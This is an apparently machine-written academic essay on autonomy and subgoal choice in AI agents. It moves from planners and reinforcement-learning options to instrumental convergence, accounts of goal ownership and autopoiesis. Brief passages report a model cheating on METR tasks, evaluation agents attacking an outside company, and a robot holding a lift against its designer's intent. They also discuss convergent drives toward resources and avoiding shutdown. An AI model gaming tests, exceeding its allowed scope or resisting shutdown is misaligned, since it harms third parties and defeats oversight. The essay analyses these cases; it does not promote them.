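A planner can work backwards from the goal, "medicines at ward". Only unloading achieves this, and it requires the robot to be at the ward with the medicines on board. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal unless it already holds. To get to the ward, the robot must first get to the second floor, which means riding the lift, and to ride the lift it must first reach it. The planner continues until every remaining condition is true at the start, then puts the actions it found in reverse order to get a plan.

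If the lift is out of order, the condition "lift working" is false, and the planner finds no plan because no action in the table makes it true. If the designer adds two actions, driving to the east lift and riding it, the planner finds the detour. If the designer also adds "call mechanic", with a working lift as its effect, getting the lift repaired becomes a possible subgoal. The designer therefore supplies the actions and their effects, and the planner decides how to combine them. The planner has little to decide with five actions, but with several hundred it may find a combination that the designer never considered.

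Castelfranchi lists planning, imitation and accidental discovery as sources of instrumental goals, and holds that a means gets its value from the end it serves. If a robot is heading for the lift to take medicines upstairs, reaching the lift is no longer worth anything to it once a porter has carried them up.

Many BDI agents leave more of this work to the programmer. In JAM, the system Huber analyses, the agent starts with a library of ready-made plans, and a plan can set further subgoals. On each cycle, JAM lists the plans that fit its current goals and beliefs, adopts the one with the highest utility, and records it on a stack. For the delivery robot, the stack might have "deliver medicines" as the top-level goal, then "reach the second floor", then "reach the main lift". This order shows which goal each step serves. A programmer who has written plans for both lifts has in effect chosen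 the possible subgoals beforehand, and the robot chooses between them when it sees the state of the building.

### The lift as a bottleneck

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If its only actions are small movements, a trip to the ward may consist of thousands of separate choices. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let an agent choose larger units, which they call *options*. An option has three parts:

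- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which determines what the agent does while the option is running
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending the option in each state

For the option "go to the main lift", the start set could be every place on the ground floor. The policy steers the robot towards the lift, and the stopping rule gives a probability of 1 at the lift and 0 everywhere else.

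The agent can compare options as it would compare single actions. The value of starting option *o* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*R* + γ^*k* *V*(*s*′)]

where *R* is the discounted reward collected on the way, *k* is the time the option takes, *s*′ is the state in which it stops, *V*(*s*′) is the value of being there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that favours earlier rewards. E stands for the average over everything that might happen.

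Suppose γ is 0.99 per minute, the robot earns no reward on the way, and being at a working lift is worth 8. The main lift is 3 minutes away and the east lift 12. Going to the main lift is worth 0.99³ × 8, or about 7.8, and going to the east lift about 7.1. If a breakdown reduces the value of being at the main lift to 5, going there is worth only about 4.9, and the robot should choose the east lift. If it learns of the breakdown halfway to the main lift, it should abandon that option. Sutton, Precup and Singh allow for such interruptions.

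If designers write the options by hand, the agent only chooses among them. To find a subgoal that nobody listed, an agent needs a way to tell promising states from others. One approach is to look for *bottlenecks*, states that many routes between different regions have to pass through.

As an example, a small map has four places on the ground floor (the pharmacy, kitchen, laundry and entrance) and four on the second floor (two wards, a store and a nurses' station), with no east wing for now. The robot can drive directly between any two places on the same floor, and from any of them to the lift. Of the 28 pairs of places, 12 are on the same floor, and the shortest route between them is direct. Every route between the other 16 pairs goes through the lift. The lift is therefore on the shortest route for about 57% of pairs, while none of the eight places is on the shortest route between any two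 others.

The robot can now create an option for reaching the lift and learn a policy for it by rewarding itself on arrival. Using the lift as a subgoal cuts the number of routes it must learn from the ground floor to the second from 16 to eight, with four to the lift and four from it. If each floor had 20 places, the number would fall from 400 to 40.

A robot without a map can estimate bottlenecks from its own trips by looking for places that are common on successful trips and rare on failed ones. It should exclude the pharmacy, where every delivery starts, because a place the robot already occupies is no use as a subgoal. Old trips can also mislead it. If the hospital opens the east wing on the same day the main lift breaks down, all 16 routes between floors will go through the east lift, but the robot's past trips will still make the main lift look like the bottleneck.

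Nobody told this robot to aim for the lift, so it has more subgoal autonomy than one that chooses from a list. But its designer decided that bottlenecks make good subgoals and chose what to reward. If the designer had told it to look for quiet places to wait, it would have chosen different subgoals in the same building.

### Plans that a language model writes

Agents built on language models usually have no table of preconditions. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the model writes what to do next, often starting with a list of steps. When the model requests a tool, such as a search or a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next step. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

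Suppose the hospital asks such an agent why deliveries to one ward are often late. It plans to fetch the robot's trip logs, calculate the delays and compare them by time of day. Half of the logs turn out to have no arrival times, so the agent switches to the records of the ward's automatic doors. No designer needed to describe those records as a substitute. The model could propose this because it learned from a vast amount of text about how people solve problems.

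This flexibility comes without a guarantee that the plan will work. A classical planner produces a sound plan as long as its descriptions of the actions are correct, but a language model may leave out a step or rely on a file that doesn't exist. A language model's plan also has less control over what the agent does next. In JAM, the stack determines which subgoal the agent is working on, whereas in a basic language-model agent the list of steps is just more text, and the model may stop following it without reporting the change.

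An agent can choose many of its own steps while people keep control of the goals. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its target of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". Such a system might choose which experiment to run first and what to do if it fails, but not which question the laboratory should study.

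Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Whether these interventions reduced the agents' autonomy over subgoals depends on what people did. A researcher who told the agent to give up on an experiment and try another took over a decision about subgoals, while one who restarted a crashed server did not. On Barber and Martin's definition, only the first intervention clearly reduces the agent's autonomy, but both count towards the same total.

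### Do subgoals stay within the designer's intention?

An agent that chooses only its subgoals can still depart from what its designer wanted. Every step serves a goal that the designer approved, and the philosopher Elena Popa even regards a machine's goals as subgoals of human ones. But a step can serve the stated goal and still be something the designer would have forbidden.

In the broken-lift example, the robot's detour through the east wing had a 90% chance of meeting the noon deadline and scored 9.4. If the robot can also signal the east lift to wait with its doors open, its chance rises to 95% and its score to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. The robot therefore holds the lift, and a patient on the way to surgery has to wait. The designer didn't intend this, but the utility function gives no weight to anyone else's use of the lift.

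Adding a penalty for holding lifts would fix this case, but the designer would also have to think of the fire doors, the charging points and the porters' trolleys. The more ways an agent has of reaching its goal, the harder it is to anticipate the objectionable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is an actual example, since it served the goal of a high score but defeated the purpose of the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a real AI company outside the evaluation (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

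A departure from the instructions can also be welcome. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by how far it goes beyond the request. With *literal help*, the robot does exactly what the pharmacist asked. With *overhelp*, it delivers the medicines and also brings back the empty trays. With *critical help*, it delivers them by a different route from the one she specified. With *hyper-critical help*, it acts on an interest she hadn't considered and doesn't fully achieve what she asked for. For example, if it finds that the patient has left the hospital, it might return the medicines to the pharmacy's refrigerator.

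Even well-meant help can cause conflict. A robot that sensibly takes the east lift may miss the nurse who is waiting at the main lift to sign for the drugs. The pharmacist may know that the new plan won't have the result the robot expects. Or the new plan may be better in every way, but the robot had no permission to change plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi see a trade-off, because the better an agent is at solving problems and planning, the less promptly it obeys and the more likely it is to produce something its client didn't expect.

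### Do most goals favour the same subgoals?

Some subgoals might be predictable even if we don't know an agent's final goal. Electricity, for example, is useful for delivering medicines, calculating digits of π and playing chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with a very wide range of final goals would have reason to pursue the same subgoals, including survival, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own intelligence, developing better technology and gaining resources. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom used it to argue that a superintelligent machine would probably be catastrophic for humanity by default, since almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources that people need.

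Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims in this argument. The weaker, the *convergent instrumental value thesis*, holds that resources, power and the rest would probably be useful to such an agent if it had them. The stronger, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, holds that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Only the second predicts behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the first. Gallow could make good use of a billion dollars but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

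One reply is that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent than for people. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

To test the stronger thesis, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks which acts they are likely to favour. A *world* is a complete way that things could turn out, and a number *D*(*W*) represents how much the agent desires world *W*. The expected utility of an act *A* is then

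EU(*A*) = Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*_A(*W*)

where *P*_A(*W*) is the probability of *W* if the agent chooses *A*, and the sum covers all worlds. No world is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, and its desire for one reveals nothing about its desire for others. With only two acts to choose from, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one act is gathering resources and the other is doing nothing.

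With three or more acts, a bias appears. If the desires follow the same normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

σ × √(Σ *P*_A(*W*)²)

If an act is certain to produce one world, its expected utility has a standard deviation of σ. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds, the standard deviation is half that, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. The certain act's expected utility is therefore more often very high or very low, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In an example with three acts of different spreads, Gallow puts the chances of choosing them at about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with a third each if there were no bias.

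This favours acts that leave less to chance, which are not necessarily the ones on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

Gallow finds that an agent making a series of decisions is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that give it more choices later. To see why it favours more choices, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice among three, and the agent's desires for all four outcomes are random. Its favourite outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. Having more choices may sometimes coincide with having more power or resources, but they are not the same. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases give at most weak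 support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

This analysis is weakest in assuming that desires are random, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument. Engineers train systems for particular tasks, and the resulting goals may be more or less prone to convergence than random ones. A robot whose goal is a single delivery by noon has little reason to secure access to the lifts for next year. If its score depended on every delivery over the next ten years, it would have much more reason to do so and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

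Sharadin (2024) criticises a different part of the argument, asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion and argues that either undermines the worrying conclusions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, finding at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent subgoal. But it expects the claim to be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A delivery robot that can hold one lift has nowhere near that much power, so the hospital would learn more by examining what the robot's utility function rewards.

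## When does a goal belong to the agent itself?

Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) requires, among other things, that an autonomous agent pursue "its own agenda". Their definition includes a thermostat but excludes a payroll program. A thermostat's agenda is whatever temperature someone chose, so "its own" may mean only that the agenda controls that device's behavior. Writers on *goal autonomy*, the ability to generate or select one's own goals, want "its own" to mean more than this, but they disagree about what else it should mean.

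### Goals that come from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, define an agent very broadly. An *object* is anything with perceivable features and a set of actions it can perform, and it becomes an *agent* when it serves a goal, whether its own or someone else's. A cup on a shelf is an object. If someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, although it has no intelligence and no goal of its own. A waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea has to work out whether it is still somebody's agent before clearing it away.

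An *autonomous agent* also has *motivations*, which are desires or preferences that can produce goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation rather than a goal because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a robot on a car production line with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to fit tyres. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to recharge, and when it is about to overheat, self-preservation leads it to pause.

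Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe write each motivation as a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength and *b* indicates whether the strength is fixed. Suppose a tyre-fitting robot has an achievement motivation with a fixed strength of 6 and a hunger motivation that starts at 1 and rises by 1 every hour. If the strongest motivation takes control, the robot fits tyres for five hours and then goes to recharge without anyone telling it to.

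In the 1995 model, however, an autonomous agent "generates" a goal by retrieving it from a repository of known goals, which every such agent has. The agent works out how far each set of goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adds the best set. If nobody had put recharging in the repository, the robot would fit tyres until its battery died, however strong its motivation to keep its energy up.

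Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all-or-nothing, because an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. They reason that if one agent gets its goals from a second, and the second from a third, the chain has to stop somewhere, and they define autonomous agents as the ones at which it stops. They also separate autonomy from independence, which does come in degrees. Someone who needs a co-author to finish a paper depends on another person, but the goal of finishing it is still hers. An agent may also choose to obey another because that serves its interests, as people defer to experts. While it obeyed, it would score 0 on Barber and Martin's scale, which measures control over decisions, but Luck and d'Inverno would still consider it as autonomous as before.

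The regress argument shows that the chain starts somewhere, but Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe need more than that, because the starting point could be the engineer who gave the robot a motivation for fitting tyres. Their sharp line is also easier to define than to apply to a machine. They set aside degrees of goal generation in a parenthesis, yet a robot that picks from three stored goals seems to have less of this ability than one that picks from three million. And since an agent formally counts as autonomous if its set of motivations isn't empty, a programmer might satisfy the definition with a single variable called "hunger".

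### Reasons for taking on someone else's goal

An agent's goals are hardly its own if anyone can overwrite them, regardless of where the goals came from. Castelfranchi describes a "double filter" that protects an agent against influence by giving it control over both its beliefs and its goals.

When the patient at the lift asks the delivery robot for water, the robot must first decide whether the request is relevant and credible. If it concludes that she does want water, it has a new belief, but not yet the goal that she get some. It adopts her goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has, which Castelfranchi calls self-interested goal adoption. For example, it might help because it expects her to move away from the lift doors once she has a drink. The interest need not be selfish, because a robot that already had the goal of keeping patients comfortable would help her for that reason.

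Promises and threats can't get a belief past the filter. Castelfranchi calls this the "Pascal law". A porter might offer to charge the robot's battery if it believes that a broken lift works, but the robot can at most act as if the lift worked. A threat can still change the robot's goals. If the robot believes that the porter will unplug it unless it moves, it has a reason to move. Other people can therefore influence its goals only indirectly, through what it believes about its situation.

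Luck and d'Inverno include a similar condition in their model. An autonomous agent adopts a proposed set of goals only if no other set in its repository would satisfy its motivations better. Unlike a cup, it can refuse to help. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe add a deliberately far-fetched case in which Steve knocks Mark out and props him up as a hat stand. Mark serves Steve's goal of holding hats without having adopted it.

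An agent that gives in to a threat or believes a good liar still acts for a reason of its own. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post based on a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, notes that agents can be wrong about their own interests and that others can influence them to adopt goals that don't serve those interests. More fundamentally, the filter tests new goals against old ones, so it can't test the goals an agent starts with. If a designer gives a robot one final goal, to do whatever the staff ask, then every order serves that goal, and the robot adopts each order for a reason of its own even though it is perfectly obedient.

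### Who chose the motivations?

The tyre-fitting robot faces the same objection. Luck and d'Inverno call it autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. But its engineers gave it the motivation of achievement and defined achievement as fitting tyres, so they largely determined the goal. In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno recommend this method to designers. They argue that autonomy in their strong sense can't be controlled from outside, but that a designer can guide the agent from inside by choosing its motivations. They describe this control as "on-board", but a critic will answer that the designer is still controlling the agent.

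Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, holds that the goals an AI system sets are always subgoals of human ones. Popa grants that such a system can learn, act by itself and choose goals to deal with particular challenges, but argues that these goals are steps towards the purpose people designed it for. One example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. This makes sense if the overall goal, which the designers set, is to get people to seek help.

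Popa contrasts machines with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction have a biological explanation and don't come from a research project. Even artificial organisms that had offspring would still count as machines in this contrast. Their designers might have let them reproduce because it used fewer resources than building every generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist to serve the project.

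Popa's main concern is responsibility. Suppose a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" here, because no programmer wrote this behaviour or could have checked for it in advance. Popa replies that people built the toy to entertain children, and that entertainment should not put a child's health at risk, so the people who designed and approved the toy are responsible. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whose goal the robot was pursuing. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay, but we wouldn't infer that the bite served one of the owner's goals.

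The reason a goal exists also doesn't always determine whose goal it is. A couple might have a child because they need help on their farm. Their plan explains why she exists, but if she grows up wanting to be a pilot, that ambition isn't a subgoal of their plan. Popa could reply that parents don't write goals into a child as engineers write them into a machine. Popa's argument would then depend on how closely the designers fixed the machine's goals, and it would weaken as machines learned more of their goals from experience.

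### A body to keep going

In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager suggests that a system's goals are its own because it has a body and is continually trying to keep that body stable.

Comparing the tyre-fitting robot with an animal shows the appeal of this view. When the robot's battery runs flat, the robot stops, and once a technician has charged it, it carries on as before. Its "hunger" is a number that the designer could just as well have linked to the colour of the tyres. An animal that goes without food for long enough breaks down and ceases to exist, so food matters to it regardless of what anyone intended. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks the related question of what makes a robot's engagement with the world meaningful for the robot, and also looks for the answer in a continuity between life and mind.

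Haselager's proposal works better for hunger than for most human goals. Someone writing a novel isn't doing it to keep her body stable, and a hunger striker is harming his body on purpose, but both seem to be pursuing their own goals. Haselager could account for these cases if having a body that must be kept stable is what enables a being to have its own goals, including goals that don't serve the body.

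Some machines also maintain themselves to a degree. A robot that keeps its balance, cools its motors and drives to its charger is working to keep its body stable. If that is enough to make a goal the robot's own, the tyre-fitting robot may qualify. A stricter criterion would require *constitutive autonomy*, in which a system's own processes produce and maintain it, as in a living cell.

### Who can revoke the agent's authority?

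Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that whether an agent is autonomous depends on whether anyone holds a *mandate* over it, not on where its goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation that records what the agent may do on the holder's behalf and that the holder can revoke. Ferreira calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it and "autonomous" if nobody does, even if all its goals came from its maker. A self-driving car is delegated, however well it drives, when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent that another agent built and then released would be autonomous from the start, whereas Popa would presumably trace its goals through both machines to a human.

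Ferreira distinguishes a mandate from ownership. The owner is responsible for the agent, keeps it running and can shut it down, while the principal decides what it is entitled to do. They may be different parties, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. An autonomous agent can therefore have an owner even though nobody has the authority to direct what it does.

A system also has to be an agent before it can be an autonomous one. Ferreira requires an agent to have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose within constraints, and adjust in response to feedback. A thermostat has a mandate, since someone chose its set point and can change it, but it doesn't judge what matters. Ferreira therefore calls it a delegated system rather than an agent.

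This theory has a practical advantage, because it is usually easier to find out who can revoke an authorisation than whose goal something is. It can still be hard to apply. Ferreira gives a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent. But the developers normally set the goal of winning and can replace it, and Ferreira also holds that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them is a principal. By that rule, the game program looks delegated. The difference between shutting a program down and changing its goal is also rather small when the same engineer can do both.

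### Three cases

The accounts diverge more clearly when we apply them to particular cases.

- Designers give a hospital's delivery robot curiosity. At night, when nobody needs a delivery, it explores the corridors where its forecasts of crowding were worst.
- A woman has hunger and curiosity because evolution gave her ancestors these drives.
- A photographer writes a program that sells her pictures online, adjusts the prices and pays for its server out of the proceeds. She dies without heirs, nobody else has the password, and the program goes on selling.

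| Account | Curious robot | Human with evolved drives | Program without an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno | Has its own goals, because curiosity generates them | Has her own goals | Has its own goals only if it has motivations |
| Popa | Has subgoals of its designers' goals | Has her own goals | Has subgoals of the photographer's goals |
| Haselager | Probably has no goals of its own | Has her own goals | Has no goals of its own, unless the server counts as a body |
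| Ferreira | Delegated while the hospital holds a mandate | Autonomous unless she is acting under someone's mandate | Autonomous if the mandate has lapsed and the program is an agent |

The table leaves out Castelfranchi's filter because the filter covers how an agent adopts new goals. Deciding whether the agent's existing goals are its own would still require one of these accounts.

Luck and d'Inverno disagree with Popa about the robot, though they could all agree on the facts. The robot explores for the sake of exploring, and would do so even in a corridor it never uses for deliveries. For its designers, its curiosity is a way to get better maps. Popa needs a further reason for letting the designers' point of view decide whose goal it is. Ferreira's verdict depends on neither point of view. On Ferreira's view, the robot would become autonomous if the hospital gave up its authority over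 it, without any change in its curiosity.

Despite the agreement that the woman's goals are her own, she didn't choose her drives any more than the robot chose its curiosity. If unchosen motivations rule out having goals of one's own, she has none either. Popa can answer that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purposes. But suppose the woman's parents had selected an embryo for curiosity because they wanted a scientist in the family. Her curiosity would then come from a human plan, as the robot's does, yet few people would conclude that her research goals belonged to her parents. This counts against treating the origin of a motivation as decisive. It doesn't show that the robot owns its goals, since she has a body to maintain, which matters on Haselager's view, and the robot may have nothing comparable.

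Ferreira's definition is meant for artificial agents, and it gives an odd result when applied to a human employee. The employee is delegated while working under an employer's instructions and autonomous in the evening, although the same ambition may drive her at both times. The definition identifies who may direct her but doesn't establish whose goals she has.

On Popa's account, the photographer's death makes no difference, because a goal can outlast the person who set it, as it does in a charitable trust. On Luck and d'Inverno's account, it may matter. If the program has no motivations, it was never autonomous, and once it serves nobody's goal, it might go back to being an object, like a cup that nobody is using. That would be a strange way to describe a program that is still adjusting its prices. On Haselager's view, the server rent is a little like food, because the program needs it to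 keep running, but if the program missed a payment and stopped, anyone with a backup could restart it.

Only under Ferreira's definition could the owner's death make the program autonomous. While she was alive, the owner could revoke its authority to sell her pictures. If that authority lapsed when she died, the program would become autonomous with the same code and goal, provided it met the conditions for being an agent. It would also breach Ferreira's requirement that every agent have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. If a niece later inherited the account and told the program to continue, it would count as delegated again, even if it kept selling the same pictures at the same prices.

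## What would it take for a machine to make its own laws?

The photographer's program changes its prices every day, but always by a formula she wrote. If tastes changed so much that she lost money on every sale, the program would keep using that formula. Some researchers call a system autonomous only if it can also make or change its formula.

### Regulating oneself and making laws

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that robotics and artificial intelligence use "autonomous" weakly, because other terms would draw the same distinctions better. For example, we can call a robot "untethered" if it carries its own battery and "unattended" if it works without an operator. Smithers also saw no single idea behind the technical uses, whereas biology, philosophy, ethics and law share essentially one idea of autonomy, that of making one's own laws and having one's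 own identity. Kant's self-legislation is one version of this idea.

The complaint would apply to the definition in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), where an autonomous system achieves a given goal without human input while following rules that constrain its behaviour. An autonomous car takes its passenger to their destination and obeys traffic laws, so both its goal and its laws come from someone else. Smithers had once used the word in much the same way. A 1992 paper by Smithers applied it to systems that achieve particular tasks reliably and robustly in real environments, according to *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007).

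The 1997 paper separates *self-regulating* systems from *self-law-making* ones. Suppose a delivery robot has to keep half a metre away from people. It regulates itself by measuring the distance and slowing down or swerving. It isn't self-law-making, because a person set the half-metre rule.

Making the law is harder to define. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, quote Smithers, who asks for processes that form their own laws of interaction, which in turn sustain the interaction that formed them. For example, the robot might happen to slow down near people. The staff learn to treat this as a signal that it needs to pass, and they step aside. Slowing down now gets the robot through faster, so it does so more often, which strengthens the staff's habit. After a few months, the corridor has a rule that nobody wrote. If the robot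 stopped slowing down for long enough, the staff would lose the habit and the rule would disappear.

Smithers argued that robots will need the ability to make their own laws to deal with the places where people live and work. The large-scale structure of such a place, a hospital for example, is stable, but its details vary unpredictably and often present the robot with new situations. An engineer could reply that a robot can also handle new situations by learning new rules, using an objective and a learning method fixed by its designers. The disagreement is then about how wide a range of situations a fixed learning method can handle.

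### Behaviour that keeps the system going

Steels distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones by requiring that they form and adapt their behaviour while they operate. This doesn't specify what the adapting is for. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) takes an answer from biology and relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. On this definition, a robot that makes every delivery on time until its battery dies behaves less intelligently than one that stops to recharge.

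According to Steels, a system behaves more intelligently when it can create and use representations, because it can then cope with more pressures from its surroundings. For example, a robot might store a number for how busy the charging dock is at each hour and go there before the rush. Steels doesn't restrict representations to formal statements that are true or false, so a number that the robot updates with experience could qualify.

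Steels's definition has trouble with machines that people maintain. A hospital repairs and recharges a robot as long as it delivers well, so good deliveries help to maintain the robot and count as intelligent behaviour. By the same reasoning, a kettle behaves intelligently when it boils water. Steels could require the system to maintain itself, but then an animal fed by its keeper would score rather badly. A machine can also maintain itself without making its own laws, since a designer can write the rule "recharge at 20%".

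### Three dimensions of control

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden proposed in 1996 that autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions. In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Wheeler presents them as three aspects of an agent's control over its own behaviour.

One factor is *history*, the extent to which the agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Suppose two identical robots leave the factory, and one spends a year in a children's hospital while the other works in a warehouse. When a ball rolls across its path, the hospital robot stops because children have often come running after balls there, and the warehouse robot drives round the ball. Nobody could predict both responses from the factory program and the ball alone.

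Another is *self-organisation*, the extent to which the mechanisms arise within the system instead of being designed from outside. A system organises itself when its parts follow only local rules and their interactions produce and maintain an overall order, with no part controlling the whole.

The remaining dimension is *reflection*, the extent to which the agent can examine its own mechanisms and change selected ones. The clearest cases are human, such as someone who notices that she interrupts people when she is nervous and trains herself to wait. Wheeler, writing before today's language-model agents, thought that the best computer models of reflection arguably still came from classical AI, in which a program manipulates explicit, language-like rules. A written rule is easier to find and change than one that exists only as a pattern across millions of numerical connections.

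### A flock without a leader

Wheeler illustrates self-organisation with a computer simulation that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each virtual bird follows three rules, which are roughly to avoid getting too close to nearby birds, to avoid getting too far from them, and to match their speed. None of these rules describes a flock, but the birds form one that holds together as it steers round obstacles.

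A simplified version of the speed rule shows how this can happen. Three birds fly in a row, and at each step every bird changes its speed to the average of its own speed and those of the birds next to it. The outer birds can't see each other.

| Step | Left bird (m/s) | Middle bird (m/s) | Right bird (m/s) | Gap between outer birds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 | 4.5 |
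| 2 | 8.75 | 9.83 | 11 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9.29 | 9.86 | 10.42 | 1.13 |

The gap halves at every step, and all three birds settle at about 9.9 metres per second, a speed that none of them started at and no programmer chose.

A programmer chose the averaging in Reynolds's flock, so the birds didn't fully make their own law. Boden's answer involves hierarchies, in which patterns that emerge at one level become the building blocks for self-organisation at the next. The mechanism that directs the behaviour has less in common with what the designer wrote at each successive level, but Reynolds's flock has only one.

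### A thermostat, a flock and a language-model agent

| System | History | Self-organisation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None |
| Simulated flock | None, because the birds' rules never change | High | None |
| Language-model agent with stored notes | Some, because its notes affect what it does later | Some, because training formed mechanisms that no engineer designed in detail | Some, because it can revise its notes and instructions |

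The entries for the language-model agent need qualifying. Its notes change with experience, but the underlying trained network usually stays the same while the agent works. Training produced the network's internal mechanisms without a detailed plan, but every adjustment served an objective that engineers chose, and a flock has no equivalent objective.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, built agents that score unusually high on reflection. The underlying language model has no memory of its own, so each time an agent wakes, the system gives it files that describe how to act and who it is. The agent can rewrite these files. One agent, called sami, at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The researchers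 later let the agents set the interval themselves. An agent that rewrites its files is amending rules in plain words, which is surprisingly close to the classical models Wheeler had in mind.

Boden's dimensions don't always produce an overall ranking. The thermostat ranks below both the flock and the language-model agent, but the flock ranks above the agent on self-organisation and below it on history and reflection. To decide which of these two is more autonomous overall, we would have to choose how much weight to give each dimension.

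### A plan for one's own life

Wheeler considers the three dimensions useful but insufficient for what he calls full autonomy. He asks what a machine would need before we should take seriously the fear of a superintelligence whose goals diverge radically from ours. He argues that it would have to arrive at its own *life-plan* and adapt that plan in light of experience and evidence. Boden hints at such a plan when she mentions individual learning histories and reflection, but she doesn't explain how an agent could come to have one. A delivery robot might learn every corridor and revise its own rules for moving through crowds, yet be unable to consider whether to keep delivering.

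Cats and toddlers presumably have no life-plan either, but they can still have some autonomy under Wheeler's requirement, because it describes the top of a graded scale. The requirement raises two old philosophical problems: what makes a plan the agent's own, and whether making one takes consciousness.

Wheeler suggests making the problem more tractable by asking whether a machine could add new *pro-attitudes* on the basis of evidence, rather than whether it could revise a life-plan. Pro-attitudes are the values, desires and beliefs that express approval or preference and guide how a person lives, and philosophers often say that an autonomous person has a set of them. Wheeler cites Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), who argue that the brain adds new pro-attitudes by Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities that AI researchers have used for decades.

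As an example, suppose a robot is 20% confident that stopping to help patients is worthwhile. It expects thanks on 60% of its stops if helping is worthwhile and on 20% if it isn't. After one patient thanks it, its confidence becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

and after a second it becomes about 69%. At some threshold the robot could add helping patients to the things it values.

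The calculation works only because someone decided that thanks are evidence of worth. If the designer had chosen deliveries per hour instead, the robot would have learned from the same patients to drive past them. Bayesian inference can therefore explain how a plan adapts to evidence, but the standard for judging that evidence has to come from elsewhere, which again raises the problem of whether the standard is the robot's own.

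### The living cell as a model

The most demanding account of self-made laws comes from biology. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in 1972 for the way living cells make themselves. A cell's chemical reactions produce molecules, some of which form its membrane, and the membrane keeps the other molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell constantly replaces its matter, but the network of reactions persists because it regenerates itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts the cell with a car factory, which makes cars rather than more factories.

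In 1979 Varela extended the idea to systems that need not be chemical. As Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, quote the definition, an autonomous system has processes that meet two conditions:

1. They form a network in which they depend on one another for their own generation.
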